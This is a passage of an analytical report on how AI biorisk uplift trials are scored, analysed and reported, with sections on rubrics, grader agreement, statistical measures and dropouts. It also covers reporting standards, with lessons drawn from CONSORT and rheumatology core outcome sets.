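Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group who had only the internet, but the control group had just six people, which makes its average unreliable. The comparison between models is also unreliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, but the two groups were made up of different people, and the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours.

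A second trial of Mythos Preview relied even more on expert opinion. Ten biologists, all with access to the model, wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Several outside experts independently judged how likely each plan was to succeed and how much the model had contributed, and they rated no plan highly on both. The trial had no control group, so the experts had to imagine what each biologist would have written without AI, which is what a trial is supposed to measure.

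Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several noticed that the model seemed most helpful on subjects they knew least about. One of them pointed out that people may be worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field. These ratings help identify a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they don't measure uplift in the sense used for trials. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and encouraged the company to scale up its human-run evaluations.

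### Partial credit and fatal errors

Rubrics usually give partial credit, so a plan can earn points for its good parts even if it would fail. This helps when nobody produces a complete plan. In Anthropic's virology trial, every participant's protocol contained at least two critical failures. A yes-or-no score would have given everyone zero and hidden the improvement between models.

But a high score can also hide a fatal error. On Anthropic's rubric, a protocol could earn 90 of the 96 points and still contain one mistake that guarantees failure, while a rougher protocol with 70 points and no such mistake might work. If AI mostly helps people write protocols of the first kind, their average score will rise even though those protocols would fail.

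OpenAI instead gave participants who missed an early step no accuracy points for later steps in that section, since they could never have reached them. This brings the score closer to real success but makes it very sensitive to single omissions. If an answer has ten steps worth a point each and only the second is missing, it scores 9 under ordinary partial credit but could score as little as 1 under OpenAI's rule. An AI that reminds people of that step would add 1 point under ordinary partial credit and up to 9 under OpenAI's rule.

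Counting critical failures separately, as Anthropic does, seems better because it keeps both kinds of information. But the average number of critical failures doesn't show how many protocols had none. Anthropic says it would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18. If each failure occurred independently with a probability of 10%, about 15% of protocols would have none. Skilled people probably avoid several errors at once, so the share could be higher. Teams should therefore report how many protocols had no critical failures, as well as the average number.

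### Whether graders agree

Two experts may give the same plan different marks, especially if the rubric uses words such as "feasible". Researchers usually check for this by having at least two people grade each plan independently and measuring how often they agree. A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when success is rare. If two graders each pass 10% of plans at random, they will agree 82% of the time, mostly because they both fail nearly everything.

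Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 90% of the plans and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these graders are much less consistent than they seem from the 90% figure.

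Grading errors can also reduce the measured uplift. Suppose 2% of the control group and 10% of the AI group write a plan that would work, a risk ratio of 5. If graders recognise every good plan but also wrongly pass 5% of the bad ones, the measured success rates become 6.9% and 14.5%, and the ratio falls to 2.1. Because most plans are bad, even a small rate of false passes can produce more false successes than real ones.

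Using more graders reduces random disagreement, though it cannot make up for a small number of participants. How the graders work together also matters. In OpenAI's trial, a virologist scored the answers, a second expert confirmed the scores and an AI model checked them again. Someone who is asked to confirm a score may hesitate to change it, so this procedure is a weaker test of agreement than two independent scores would be. According to a blog post by the company AI CERTs, RAND's graders used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements until they approach a consensus. That can produce better final scores, but the team should also keep the first ones, because some of the final agreement comes from the discussion itself.

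### Hiding the group from graders

In the laboratory trial, code names were enough to hide who had used AI, because a tube of cells looks the same whether or not AI was used. Text is harder to disguise, because its style can reveal its source. OpenAI did not tell its graders which answers came from people with GPT-4, but a long answer full of neat lists may have given it away. A grader who recognises AI writing might trust it too much, or mark it more harshly after seeing many confident mistakes. Anthropic does not say in its account of the virology trial whether graders knew which group had written each protocol.

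Teams can test whether a plan's text reveals which group it came from by asking graders to guess the group after they score each plan. If there are two equal groups and graders guess correctly about half the time, the text probably revealed little. If they are right 80% of the time, readers should be more cautious about the scores.

A team can also give all participants the same template, with a word limit for each part. This hides some differences in style and reduces the reward for writing a lot. An editor could hide more by rewriting the plans before grading, but could accidentally correct an error or introduce one.

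### Secret rubrics and shared sample answers

OpenAI withheld its tasks and rubrics for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell what participants had to do to earn a point. A gain of 0.88 on its 10-point scale can't be compared with a gain of 0.88 on RAND's 9-point scale, or with 2.3 fewer critical failures on Anthropic's list. Even if two companies used a 10-point scale, one could award half of its points for facts that are easy to find online, while the other awarded none for them.

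Secrecy also makes it hard to compare one company's results over time. If the company adopts stricter criteria between two models, average scores may fall even though the newer model is more helpful. A version number for each rubric would at least show that the rubric had changed.

Companies can disclose much about a rubric without publishing it. Anthropic disclosed that its rubric had 96 points and 18 critical failures, and OpenAI explained how a missed step affected later points. Readers can tell from these details how much partial credit a plan could get and whether a fatal error could go unnoticed, but they learn nothing about how to carry out the work.

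Shared sample answers would make scores even easier to compare. Several teams could agree on about 20 written plans for a harmless laboratory task, ranging from useless to excellent, and mix them with the plans their graders mark. If one team's graders give the samples an average of 6 and another's give them 4.5 using the same rubric, the second team's graders are stricter by 1.5 points, and readers can allow for that. Teams could also reuse some samples each year to check whether their graders' standards have changed.

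The set should include a fluent plan with a fatal error and a short, badly written plan that works. It should also include equally good plans by people and by AI, to show whether graders favour either style. Ideally, laboratory staff would try out every plan beforehand, so that the set could test whether graders are right as well as whether they agree with each other.

Sample answers would show how strict graders are on a harmless task, but the same graders may be stricter or more lenient about dangerous work, where fewer of them have practical experience. Sample answers also can't make two different tasks equally difficult, or show that a secret rubric covers the errors that matter. If the samples leak, a company could train its graders to give the expected scores.

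Mouton and colleagues object more generally to standardising this kind of exercise. Real attacks often differ from those predicted, so evaluators who all test the same few scenarios may miss other threats. This is a good reason to let teams choose different scenarios, but it applies much less to grading, because two teams can study completely different threats and still find out whether one of them marks more strictly.

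### What to record about scoring

Teams could share nearly everything in this table without revealing a task or a rubric. The exceptions are raw readings and detailed results for sensitive tasks, which they may have to share only with trusted evaluators.

| What the record covers | Minimum facts to record |
|---|---|
| All endpoints | Which endpoint was the main one and when the team registered it; every other endpoint it measured; the number of people in each group who succeeded |
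| Changes | Every change to a pass mark, key or rubric, with the date, the reason, and whether the team had seen any results or knew who was in which group; results under both the old and the new version |
| Instrument readings | What the instrument measured and what that stood for; the pass mark; individual readings or success rates at several marks; number of samples per person and whether staff retested successful ones |
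| Answer keys | Number of questions and answer options; how the team checked the key; number of questions it dropped |
| Rubrics | Version, number of points and rules for partial credit; number of possible fatal errors; average score, average number of fatal errors and number of plans with none |
| Graders | Number per plan and their fields; whether they scored independently; agreement before any discussion; whether they could guess who had used AI; their scores on any shared sample answers |

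## How results become a single uplift figure

After scoring its participants, a team usually reduces the two groups' results to one number. That number can change a great deal depending on which formula the team uses and which participants it counts.

### Four ways to compare two groups

Let *p*₁ be the success rate in the AI group and *p*₀ the success rate in the control group. The usual measures are:

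- risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀
- difference in success rates = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]
- ratio of average scores = average score in the AI group / average score in the control group

In the cell culture task of the laboratory trial, 53 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 controls (55.3%). The risk ratio is 1.25 and the difference is 13.6 percentage points, or about one extra success for every seven people given AI. The odds of success were 2.21 in the AI group (53 successes to 24 failures) and 1.24 in the control group (42 to 34), so the odds ratio is 1.79. A reader who didn't know that "1.79 times" referred to odds might think AI had nearly doubled the success rate.

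With a risk ratio, the size of the effect depends on whether a team counts successes or failures. AI raised the success rate by 25% but cut the failure rate by 30%, from 44.7% to 31.2%. The odds ratio is consistent, because its value for failure is 1 divided by its value for success. This is one reason statisticians like odds ratios, although few other people think in odds.

### Why the starting level matters

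Readers can convert an odds ratio (OR) into a risk ratio if they know the control group's success rate:

risk ratio = OR / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × OR)

The table applies this to an odds ratio of 2. The 6.6% row uses the control group's success rate for the core workflow, and the 55.3% row uses its success rate for cell culture.

| Control group's success rate | AI group's success rate | Risk ratio | Difference |
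|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.98 | 1 point |
| 6.6% | 12.4% | 1.88 | 6 points |
| 20% | 33.3% | 1.67 | 13 points |
| 55.3% | 71.2% | 1.29 | 16 points |
| 80% | 88.9% | 1.11 | 9 points |

When success is rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost the same. When success is common, they are far apart.

This matters most when someone applies a trial's result to a harder task. Suppose only 1% of people could complete a real project without AI, and AI helps as much as it did with cell culture. If "as much" means the same risk ratio, 1.25% would succeed with AI. The same odds ratio gives 1.8%, and the same percentage-point difference gives 14.6%. The trial cannot show which of these, if any, would hold, so a forecast should state which measure it assumes stays constant.

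### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The main result from Zhang and colleagues, 4.16, is almost certainly an odds ratio, like its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87), although it reads like a risk ratio. The reported accuracy of "over 17%" with LLMs also fits an odds ratio. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would give 21%.

The formula above converts the figure to a risk ratio of about 3.6, with a range of 2.4 to 5.3 if the 5% is exact. The estimated increase in accuracy is still large, but less than fourfold.

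The paper's appendix describes the statistical models for participants' written comments but not the one behind the 4.16 odds ratio. This matters because an odds ratio also depends on what the model adjusts for. Suppose 50% of controls answer an easy question correctly and 5% answer a hard one correctly. If AI multiplies the odds by 4 on each question, the success rates rise to 80% and 17.4%. Average accuracy across the two questions rises from 27.5% to 48.7%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.5. Both odds ratios are correct, but only the 4 accounts for the difference in difficulty between the questions. Zhang and colleagues say they adjusted for variability, so their 4.16 may be closer to this adjusted kind. If so, a team that calculated an odds ratio from its overall percentages would get a lower figure for the same uplift.

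An overall figure also depends on the mix of tasks. The ratio of average scores was 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test and 4.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but 0.9 on Long-Form Virology. A team that gave more weight to long design problems could have reported much less uplift from the same participants.

### Ratios of rubric scores

If participants can only get a question right or wrong, the average score is the share of right answers, and the ratio of averages is a risk ratio. With a partial-credit rubric, the ratio of averages is not a risk ratio, because zero points rarely means zero chance of success.

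The ratio between two average scores depends on where the scoring scale puts zero. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point at which water freezes. Similarly, suppose that plans written without AI score 40 out of 100 on average and plans written with AI score 60, a ratio of 1.5. If 20 of those points are for basic facts that everyone includes, a stricter team might not award them. The same plans would then average 20 and 40, and the ratio would rise to 2.

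Readers also can't infer success rates from the ratio of average scores. Suppose the control group averages 40 points and the AI group 60, a ratio of 1.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. If a plan needs 30 points to work, 75% of the control group's plans and 98% of the AI group's would work, a risk ratio of 1.3. If it needs 80 points, 0.4% and 9% would work, a risk ratio of about 24.

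The difference in average scores doesn't depend on where a rubric sets zero. If everyone's score drops by 20 points, a 20-point difference between the groups stays the same. But readers still can't compare differences between trials that use different rubrics.

### Whom to count when people drop out

Hong and colleagues' main analysis included everyone assigned to a group. They also ran a per-protocol analysis of only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early.

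| Cell culture | Control group | AI group | Difference | Risk ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Only the second analysis has a P value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

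The first analysis estimates the effect of offering people AI, including any effect on whether they give up. The second tries to estimate the effect on people who keep going.

Kahan and colleagues describe a case where it makes sense to leave people out. In a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, some patients have their operation cancelled after assignment. They never receive the fluids, so including them pulls the measured effect towards zero. Similarly, two people in the AI group of the laboratory trial left within 48 hours without using an LLM.

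Leaving out everyone who quits is riskier, because AI may affect who quits. Suppose two groups each have 50 strong participants, 80% of whom would succeed if they stayed, and 50 weak ones, 20% of whom would. AI doesn't improve anyone's work, but it keeps people motivated, so nobody in the AI group leaves, while 30 of the weak controls do. Among those who stay, 44 of 70 controls succeed (63%), compared with 50 of 100 people in the AI group, so AI appears to do harm. Counting those who quit as failures gives 44% for the controls and 50% for the AI group, which correctly shows that more people succeed if they have AI.

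The laboratory trial shows little sign of this. In that trial, 12 controls and 13 people in the AI group did not meet the attendance rule, and four of these 25, two from each group, had succeeded at cell culture. Excluding the 25 removes a similar number of people from each group, most of whom had failed, so both success rates rise by a similar proportion. The difference between the rates therefore grows, but the risk ratio hardly changes. The two analyses agree much more closely than their P values suggest.

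Counting people who leave a trial as failures defines success as both staying in the trial and completing the task. Kahan and colleagues call this a composite strategy, in which researchers make an event such as leaving part of the outcome. It suits a threat assessment if attackers would give up as readily as volunteers do. But a volunteer may leave for a summer job, and a determined attacker is probably more like the people who stayed. Teams should report results both for everyone and for only those who stayed, with the first as the main result.

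### One-sided tests

All of these P values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether AI helps. A two-sided test also checks whether AI hinders, and its P value is usually about twice as large. For cell culture, it would be about 0.10 with everyone included and about 0.05 in the per-protocol analysis. A team using two-sided tests on the same data could have found nothing clearly significant.

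Hong and colleagues preregistered the one-sided test because they wanted to know whether AI increased success. The choice is reasonable, but the test doesn't check whether AI reduced success. For the core workflow, where the AI group did slightly worse, P was 0.759. If AI had greatly reduced success, P would have been close to 1, which is easy to mistake for "no effect".

The choice of statistical test can also determine whether a result is significant. The team originally registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works poorly when successes are rare. Before learning who was in which group, it switched to Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative. The switch was justified, given how few people completed the harder tasks, but it raised the P value for the cell culture counts, with everyone included, from about 0.04 to above 0.05. The size of the effect and its uncertainty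 are therefore a better starting point for comparing trials than significance.

### Combining five tasks into one estimate

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. Under this model, the probability that AI helps was 85.5%.

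The model assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so results on each task provide some information about the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. These assumptions can change a result considerably. For the core workflow, the observed risk ratio is 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32. Four successes against five are very weak evidence on their own, so the estimate depends heavily on the other evidence, most of which favoured AI.

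This is the source of the range in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which puts uplift for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. Readers who see only that range could think it comes directly from the number of people who finished.

The assumption that the tasks are related is plausible but hard to check with only five. LLMs gave better help with cell culture than with cloning, so the effect on a new task could depend on which of these it resembles. The risk ratio of 1.42 is also an average over tasks like these five, whose control success rates ranged from 6.6% to 77.6%. If AI multiplies the odds of success by a similar amount on every task, the risk ratio would be higher on a task that almost nobody can complete without AI.

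The team also did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which gave it more freedom in choosing a model. The four models it compared gave similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate is still weaker evidence than a registered result of the same size.

The upper limit of 2.62 may be more useful than the estimate of 1.42 for deciding on safeguards. Suppose a company would add safeguards if a model tripled novices' success rate. One trial estimates a risk ratio of 1.1, with an interval of 0.3 to 4, and another estimates 1.5, with an interval of 1.2 to 1.9. Only the second trial rules out a tripling, even though its estimate is higher. Using the upper limit also keeps a company from being reassured by a very small trial just because it detected no uplift.

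The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to novices like these, using mid-2025 models on similar tasks, and it depends on the same assumptions as the 1.42.

### Numerical thresholds for uplift

Developers rarely say how much uplift would be too much. Anthropic did in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Using simple modelling of how uplift adds to risk, Anthropic judged that total uplift of 5 times or more would bring significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

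Anthropic compared these limits with its trial of written acquisition plans. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported uplift as the ratio of average rubric scores, not of success rates, which gave 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

The result for Opus 4 is just below 2.8, and small changes in scoring could have pushed it above that. If 10 of every 100 points were for things that everyone included, removing them would leave averages of 15 for the controls and 53 for the Opus 4 group, a ratio of 3.5. Dropouts could matter almost as much in a trial this small. If nine controls averaged 25% and a tenth control had left without submitting a plan, scoring the missing plan as zero would lower the average to 22.5% and raise the ratio to 2.8. Anthropic did not treat the result as a clear pass, and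 gave Opus 4 the stricter safety level.

Anthropic set the limits of 2.8 and 5 for an earlier system of safety levels, so they are best read as part of the reasoning behind a 2025 decision, not as current rules. Its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, like OpenAI's High and Critical levels, describe in words the kind of help that would be dangerous. Anthropic's later limit of 1.8 critical failures isn't a ratio.

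It is tempting to compare other trials with the old limits anyway. On that reading, the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 would be acceptable and the computer-based trial's 4.16 would be worrying. But the figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | Shares of people who succeeded at cell culture |
| 1.42 | Predicted success rates on a typical laboratory task |
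| 2.53 | Average rubric scores for written plans |
| 4.16 | Odds of answering a biology question correctly |

A threshold is only meaningful if the company also states the measure, the task and the control group's expected success rate. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 20% to 60% would both count as threefold uplift, but the second adds 200 times as many successful people.

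### Exchanging counts instead of ratios

Most of these problems would disappear if teams shared the results behind their ratios. For a yes-or-no endpoint, the four numbers needed are the size of each group and the number of people in each who succeeded. A reader who knows that 53 of 77 people succeeded in one group and 42 of 76 in the other can calculate all three measures of success and their uncertainty, and run whichever test they prefer. A risk ratio of 1.25 alone could mean that success rose from 55% to 69% or from 4% to 5%.

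Withholding the counts may not keep the success rates secret. If a company publishes both the risk ratio and the odds ratio, anyone can rearrange the conversion formula to calculate the control group's success rate. For example, a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.79 give a control group success rate of about 55%.

Adding up the counts from several trials can be misleading, however. Suppose that in a trial with an easy task, 16 of 20 people succeed with AI and 60 of 80 without it, and that in a trial with a hard task, 16 of 80 succeed with AI and 3 of 20 without it. AI raises the success rate by 5 percentage points in both trials. But adding the trials together gives 32 of 100 with AI and 63 of 100 without it, because most people with AI attempted the hard task and most people without it attempted the easy one. Comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results avoids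 this problem.

For rubric scores, teams should share the whole distribution, either as a list of scores or as the number of people in each range. If each person answered many questions, teams should also group the results by person, because 400 answers from 10 people are weaker evidence about novices in general than one answer from each of 400 people. Teams also need to state how many people in each group dropped out and how they scored those people, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different rule for dropouts.

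## Existing reporting rules and the example of clinical research

Teams can share counts, rubric versions and dropout rules only if they recorded them, and each team currently decides what to record. Several organisations have published advice on testing AI models for biological risks and reporting the results. Some of it covers trials with people, but none of the documents below provides a common definition of a novice, a standard control group or a shared endpoint.

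Trial rules can require every team to report what it did, such as what its control group could use, or to follow the same design, such as giving the control group internet access without AI. Reporting rules help readers see why two results might differ, but often don't let them correct for the difference. Design rules remove the difference, but leave each team somewhat less free to study the threat it cares about most.

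### What the current documents cover

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts and settled on 28 criteria, such as whether a report gives the exact model version, the number of test questions and the level of agreement between graders. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns all 28 points.

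These criteria are for benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions by itself. Some of them concern human baselines, but these measure how well people do on the same test, not how much a model's help improves their results. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) contains a separate checklist for such baselines.

STREAM deals with uplift trials in an appendix, which draws on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that teams report:

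- how they defined groups such as novices, how they recruited participants, and what the sample is too small to show;
- what they did to stop participants breaking the rules, and any notable cases;
- what AI training and experience participants had, which models they used, and whether safeguards were on;
- how they chose the task and the way of measuring success, and whether they consulted experts.

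The appendix also raises a problem specific to laboratories. If participants share equipment, one person's mistake can contaminate the next user's samples. Their failures are then connected, and an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the result's precision.

McCaslin and colleagues call this guidance preliminary. Its recommendations don't include naming the main endpoint in advance or explaining how dropouts were counted, although the appendix refers readers to medical guidelines that cover both. A team could follow every recommendation and still produce a result that can't be compared with another team's.

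The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is less specific. The report describes emerging practices among members of the Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For trials with people, it recommends suitable control groups, large enough samples, random assignment and blinding where appropriate. Two teams could both say they had followed this advice even if one compared a new model with the internet and the other compared it with an older model.

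The same report suggests that uplift trials may be too expensive to run on every model, and that companies might instead run them periodically and apply the results to similar models. This is sensible given the cost, but it makes comparability more important, because a company would be relying on a trial of a different model from the one it plans to release.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, covers who should see the details of an evaluation. The Forum would generally publish participants' backgrounds, the models tested, the broad method, the main findings and the limitations. It would share detailed methods only with trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers, or keep them private. The brief doesn't specify whether the control group's rules count as broad or detailed. A team could therefore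 withhold those rules, even though they reveal nothing about biology and readers need them to interpret the result. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no later title specific to uplift trials.

The EU's rules have more legal force. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models.

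CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must evaluate each risk they identify, for example through benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour, or human uplift studies. Since uplift studies are only one example, a company could probably comply without running any. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods to get the best performance out of a model, and to match those methods to the abilities of the people who might misuse it. This rule is relevant to whether a trial should train its participants, but each company decides who the potential misusers are.

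Companies must also submit a safety report before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU's AI Office may therefore receive confidential reports that no outside researcher has, from several companies. It could compare their trials much more easily if the reports contained the same kinds of information.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) offers voluntary guidelines. NIST, the institute's parent agency, says the second public draft, from January 2025, includes a new appendix on evaluating models. The guidelines concern marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds. That suggests comparing a model with what people could already use, but the definition leaves open whether this includes other AI models. In the earlier example with invented success rates, that choice alone changed the measured uplift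 from 15 points to 4.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* is a checklist for both carrying out and reporting evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues say its suggestions include registering the analysis in advance and providing scores for comparison. They also recommend its discussion of uplift studies.

| Document | Trials with people or tests of models | Does it bind anyone? | Report choices or make the same ones? |
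|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM's 28 criteria | Tests of models | No | Report choices |
| STREAM's appendix | Trials with people | No | Report choices |
| Frontier Model Forum's capability report | Both | No | Neither; it describes good practice in general terms |
| Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers | Both | No | Report choices, with details for some readers only |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Both | Signing is optional, but the law behind it is binding | Meet a general standard and report to the regulator |
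| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Both | No | Follow general practices and disclose them |
| RAND's suggestions | Both | No | Plan and report choices |

### What company reports leave out

Developers' own reports, often called system cards, are the main public source on confidential trials. Reed and two co-authors (2025) checked three system cards against STREAM's criteria: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked only at benchmarks, so they did not cover Anthropic's uplift trial.

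Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on that trial, in which novices wrote acquisition plans, as an example of a published result that omits important details for safety reasons. McCaslin and colleagues also mention the trial and warn that such tests are less valuable if outsiders can't examine how the company ran them.

Anthropic described the virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview more fully, but did not report whether graders knew which participants had used the model. STREAM's criteria for human-graded benchmarks cover the grading process, so Anthropic would probably have reported this if the criteria had been extended to uplift trials. The second Mythos Preview trial had no control group, a flaw that better reporting would not have fixed.

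### Proposals that need teams to cooperate

Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested many improvements. A team can make some of them, such as training its participants, on its own. Four others depend on cooperation between teams or with AI companies.

One option is a shared library of tasks. Designing and piloting a laboratory task is expensive, and each team largely starts from scratch. A group of organisations could each contribute a few tasks and use everyone else's. One interviewee also suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its task represents the real work and what different results would mean. If they agreed in advance that it would be alarming for 20% of novices to finish, a company whose model reached that level would find it harder to argue that the task was too easy to matter.

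According to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, are already sharing the cost of a large laboratory trial with novices. A single trial that several companies accept avoids the problem of comparing separate trials, but it can't test each company's next model.

The interviewees also proposed conventions for control groups and baselines, including standard bundles of resources for common settings. But they wanted each control group to suit the decision the trial will inform. These aims conflict when trials serve different purposes, because deciding whether to release a model requires a different control group from measuring AI's total effect.

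AI companies would have to supply fixed, clearly labelled model versions. Paskov and colleagues point out that companies wouldn't need to release these versions publicly, because researchers could use them in a secure environment. Companies may still object to the expense of running an old model, or to the risk of keeping a copy available with its safety filters off.

The last proposal is tiered access to details, with advisory boards of scientists and security experts judging what is safe to share. The Forum's reporting tiers are an early version. One weakness is that the right tier for several kinds of information, including the main findings, can depend on the results. If teams are more likely to withhold worrying findings, the public record will look too reassuring.

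For example, suppose teams run 20 trials, of which 10 produce a risk ratio of 1.2 and 10 produce a ratio of 3. If the teams publish all the low results but only three of the high ones, the average published ratio is about 1.6, although the average of all 20 is 2.1. If teams had to enter each trial in a public register before starting it, readers could at least see that seven results were missing.

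Paskov and colleagues think many of these problems will persist unless the field coordinates. Medical researchers had similar problems and have worked on them for about 30 years.

### Reporting standards in medicine

In the 1990s, readers of medical journals often couldn't tell how researchers had assigned patients to groups in a trial or what had happened to those who dropped out. A group of researchers and journal editors responded in 1996 with CONSORT, a list of what every report of a randomised trial should include. The 2025 version has 30 items and a flow diagram, which shows how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many dropped out and how many they analysed. A companion standard, SPIRIT, covers the plan that researchers write before a trial.

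CONSORT is a reporting rule that requires authors to name their main outcome and any changes to it, but does not specify which outcome to choose. It would need few changes to suit uplift trials, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend it to teams that run such trials.

Trial reports seem to be more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT. In 2012, Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials and found that endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was that reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain how the team hid upcoming assignments from the people enrolling patients. Better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, so the standard may not account for all of the difference.

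Authors don't always follow CONSORT, even when the journal endorses it. In a 2019 study, Goldacre and colleagues looked at 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, and checked the reported outcomes against those the researchers had originally planned to report. In 58 of the trials, they found discrepancies serious enough that they wrote to the journal. On average, each trial report added about five outcomes without declaring them. The team could find these discrepancies only because the original plans were available. If an AI company's plan is confidential, somebody outside the company would need to hold a dated copy to make the same check possible.

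### How rheumatology agreed on its endpoints

Even fully reported trials are hard to compare if they measure different things. Trials in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, had this problem in the 1980s. Some counted swollen joints, others relied more on patients' pain or on blood tests, and American and European researchers tended to prefer different measures. Two good trials of different drugs might have had no outcome in common that a reader could use to compare the drugs.

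In 1992, researchers met in Maastricht to discuss the evidence for each measure and vote on which ones every trial should include. The meeting became a regular conference called OMERACT. Its work led to a core outcome set that the World Health Organization and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology backed in 1994. Every trial should measure:

- pain;
- physical disability;
- the number of tender joints;
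- the number of swollen joints;
- the patient's overall assessment;
- the doctor's overall assessment;
- inflammation, using a blood test.

In trials lasting a year or more, researchers should also take images of the joints. They could still measure anything else and choose their own main outcome.

The set specifies what to measure but not exactly how. Researchers might examine 28 joints in one trial and 68 in another, or use different disability questionnaires. The same problem would arise in uplift trials if researchers agreed to record "success at cell culture" without agreeing on how long the cells must stay healthy. That would leave room for large differences, as the pass marks in the laboratory trial showed.

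Uptake was slow but eventually high. In 2017, Kirkham, Clarke and Williamson examined 273 drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis registered between 2002 and 2016. Roughly four in five measured, or planned to measure, the full set of outcomes.

Several things probably helped. In 1995, the American College of Rheumatology used the same seven measures to define response to treatment as an improvement of at least 20% on both joint counts and on at least three of the other five measures. American and European drug regulators accepted this kind of endpoint, so companies seeking drug approval had a strong reason to collect the data. The researchers who designed the set also ran many of the trials.

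Core sets are used much less in trials of other diseases. In 2021, Hughes, Clarke and Williamson reviewed studies of uptake and found that the share of trials using a full core set ranged from 82% for rheumatoid arthritis to none for gout. OMERACT had also endorsed a set for gout, another joint disease, so a published list backed by a respected organisation is not enough to ensure uptake. Some researchers don't know that a core set exists, and others find it too burdensome or consider some of its outcomes irrelevant to their trial.

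### How a panel chooses a core set

Many newer core outcome sets begin with a Delphi survey. Panel members separately rate each proposed outcome from 1 to 9, see how others rated it, and rate it again. A common rule is to include an outcome if at least 70% of the panel rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. A meeting then settles the outcomes the panel couldn't agree on.

Suppose 40 people vote on whether every uplift trial should record the furthest step each participant reached. If 30 rate this outcome 7 or higher and 4 rate it 3 or lower, the panel includes it. If 8 rate it 3 or lower, the panel has not agreed, even though three quarters of its members still consider the outcome essential. The rule protects minorities, but a few companies could also use it to block an outcome they dislike.

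Who sits on the panel therefore affects which outcomes are chosen. The original arthritis set didn't include fatigue. After patients began to attend OMERACT and described how much fatigue affected them, the conference recommended in 2006 that trials measure it too. A panel of only AI company staff might similarly overlook an outcome that matters to governments, such as how many people came close to finishing.

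### Agreeing before anyone knows the results

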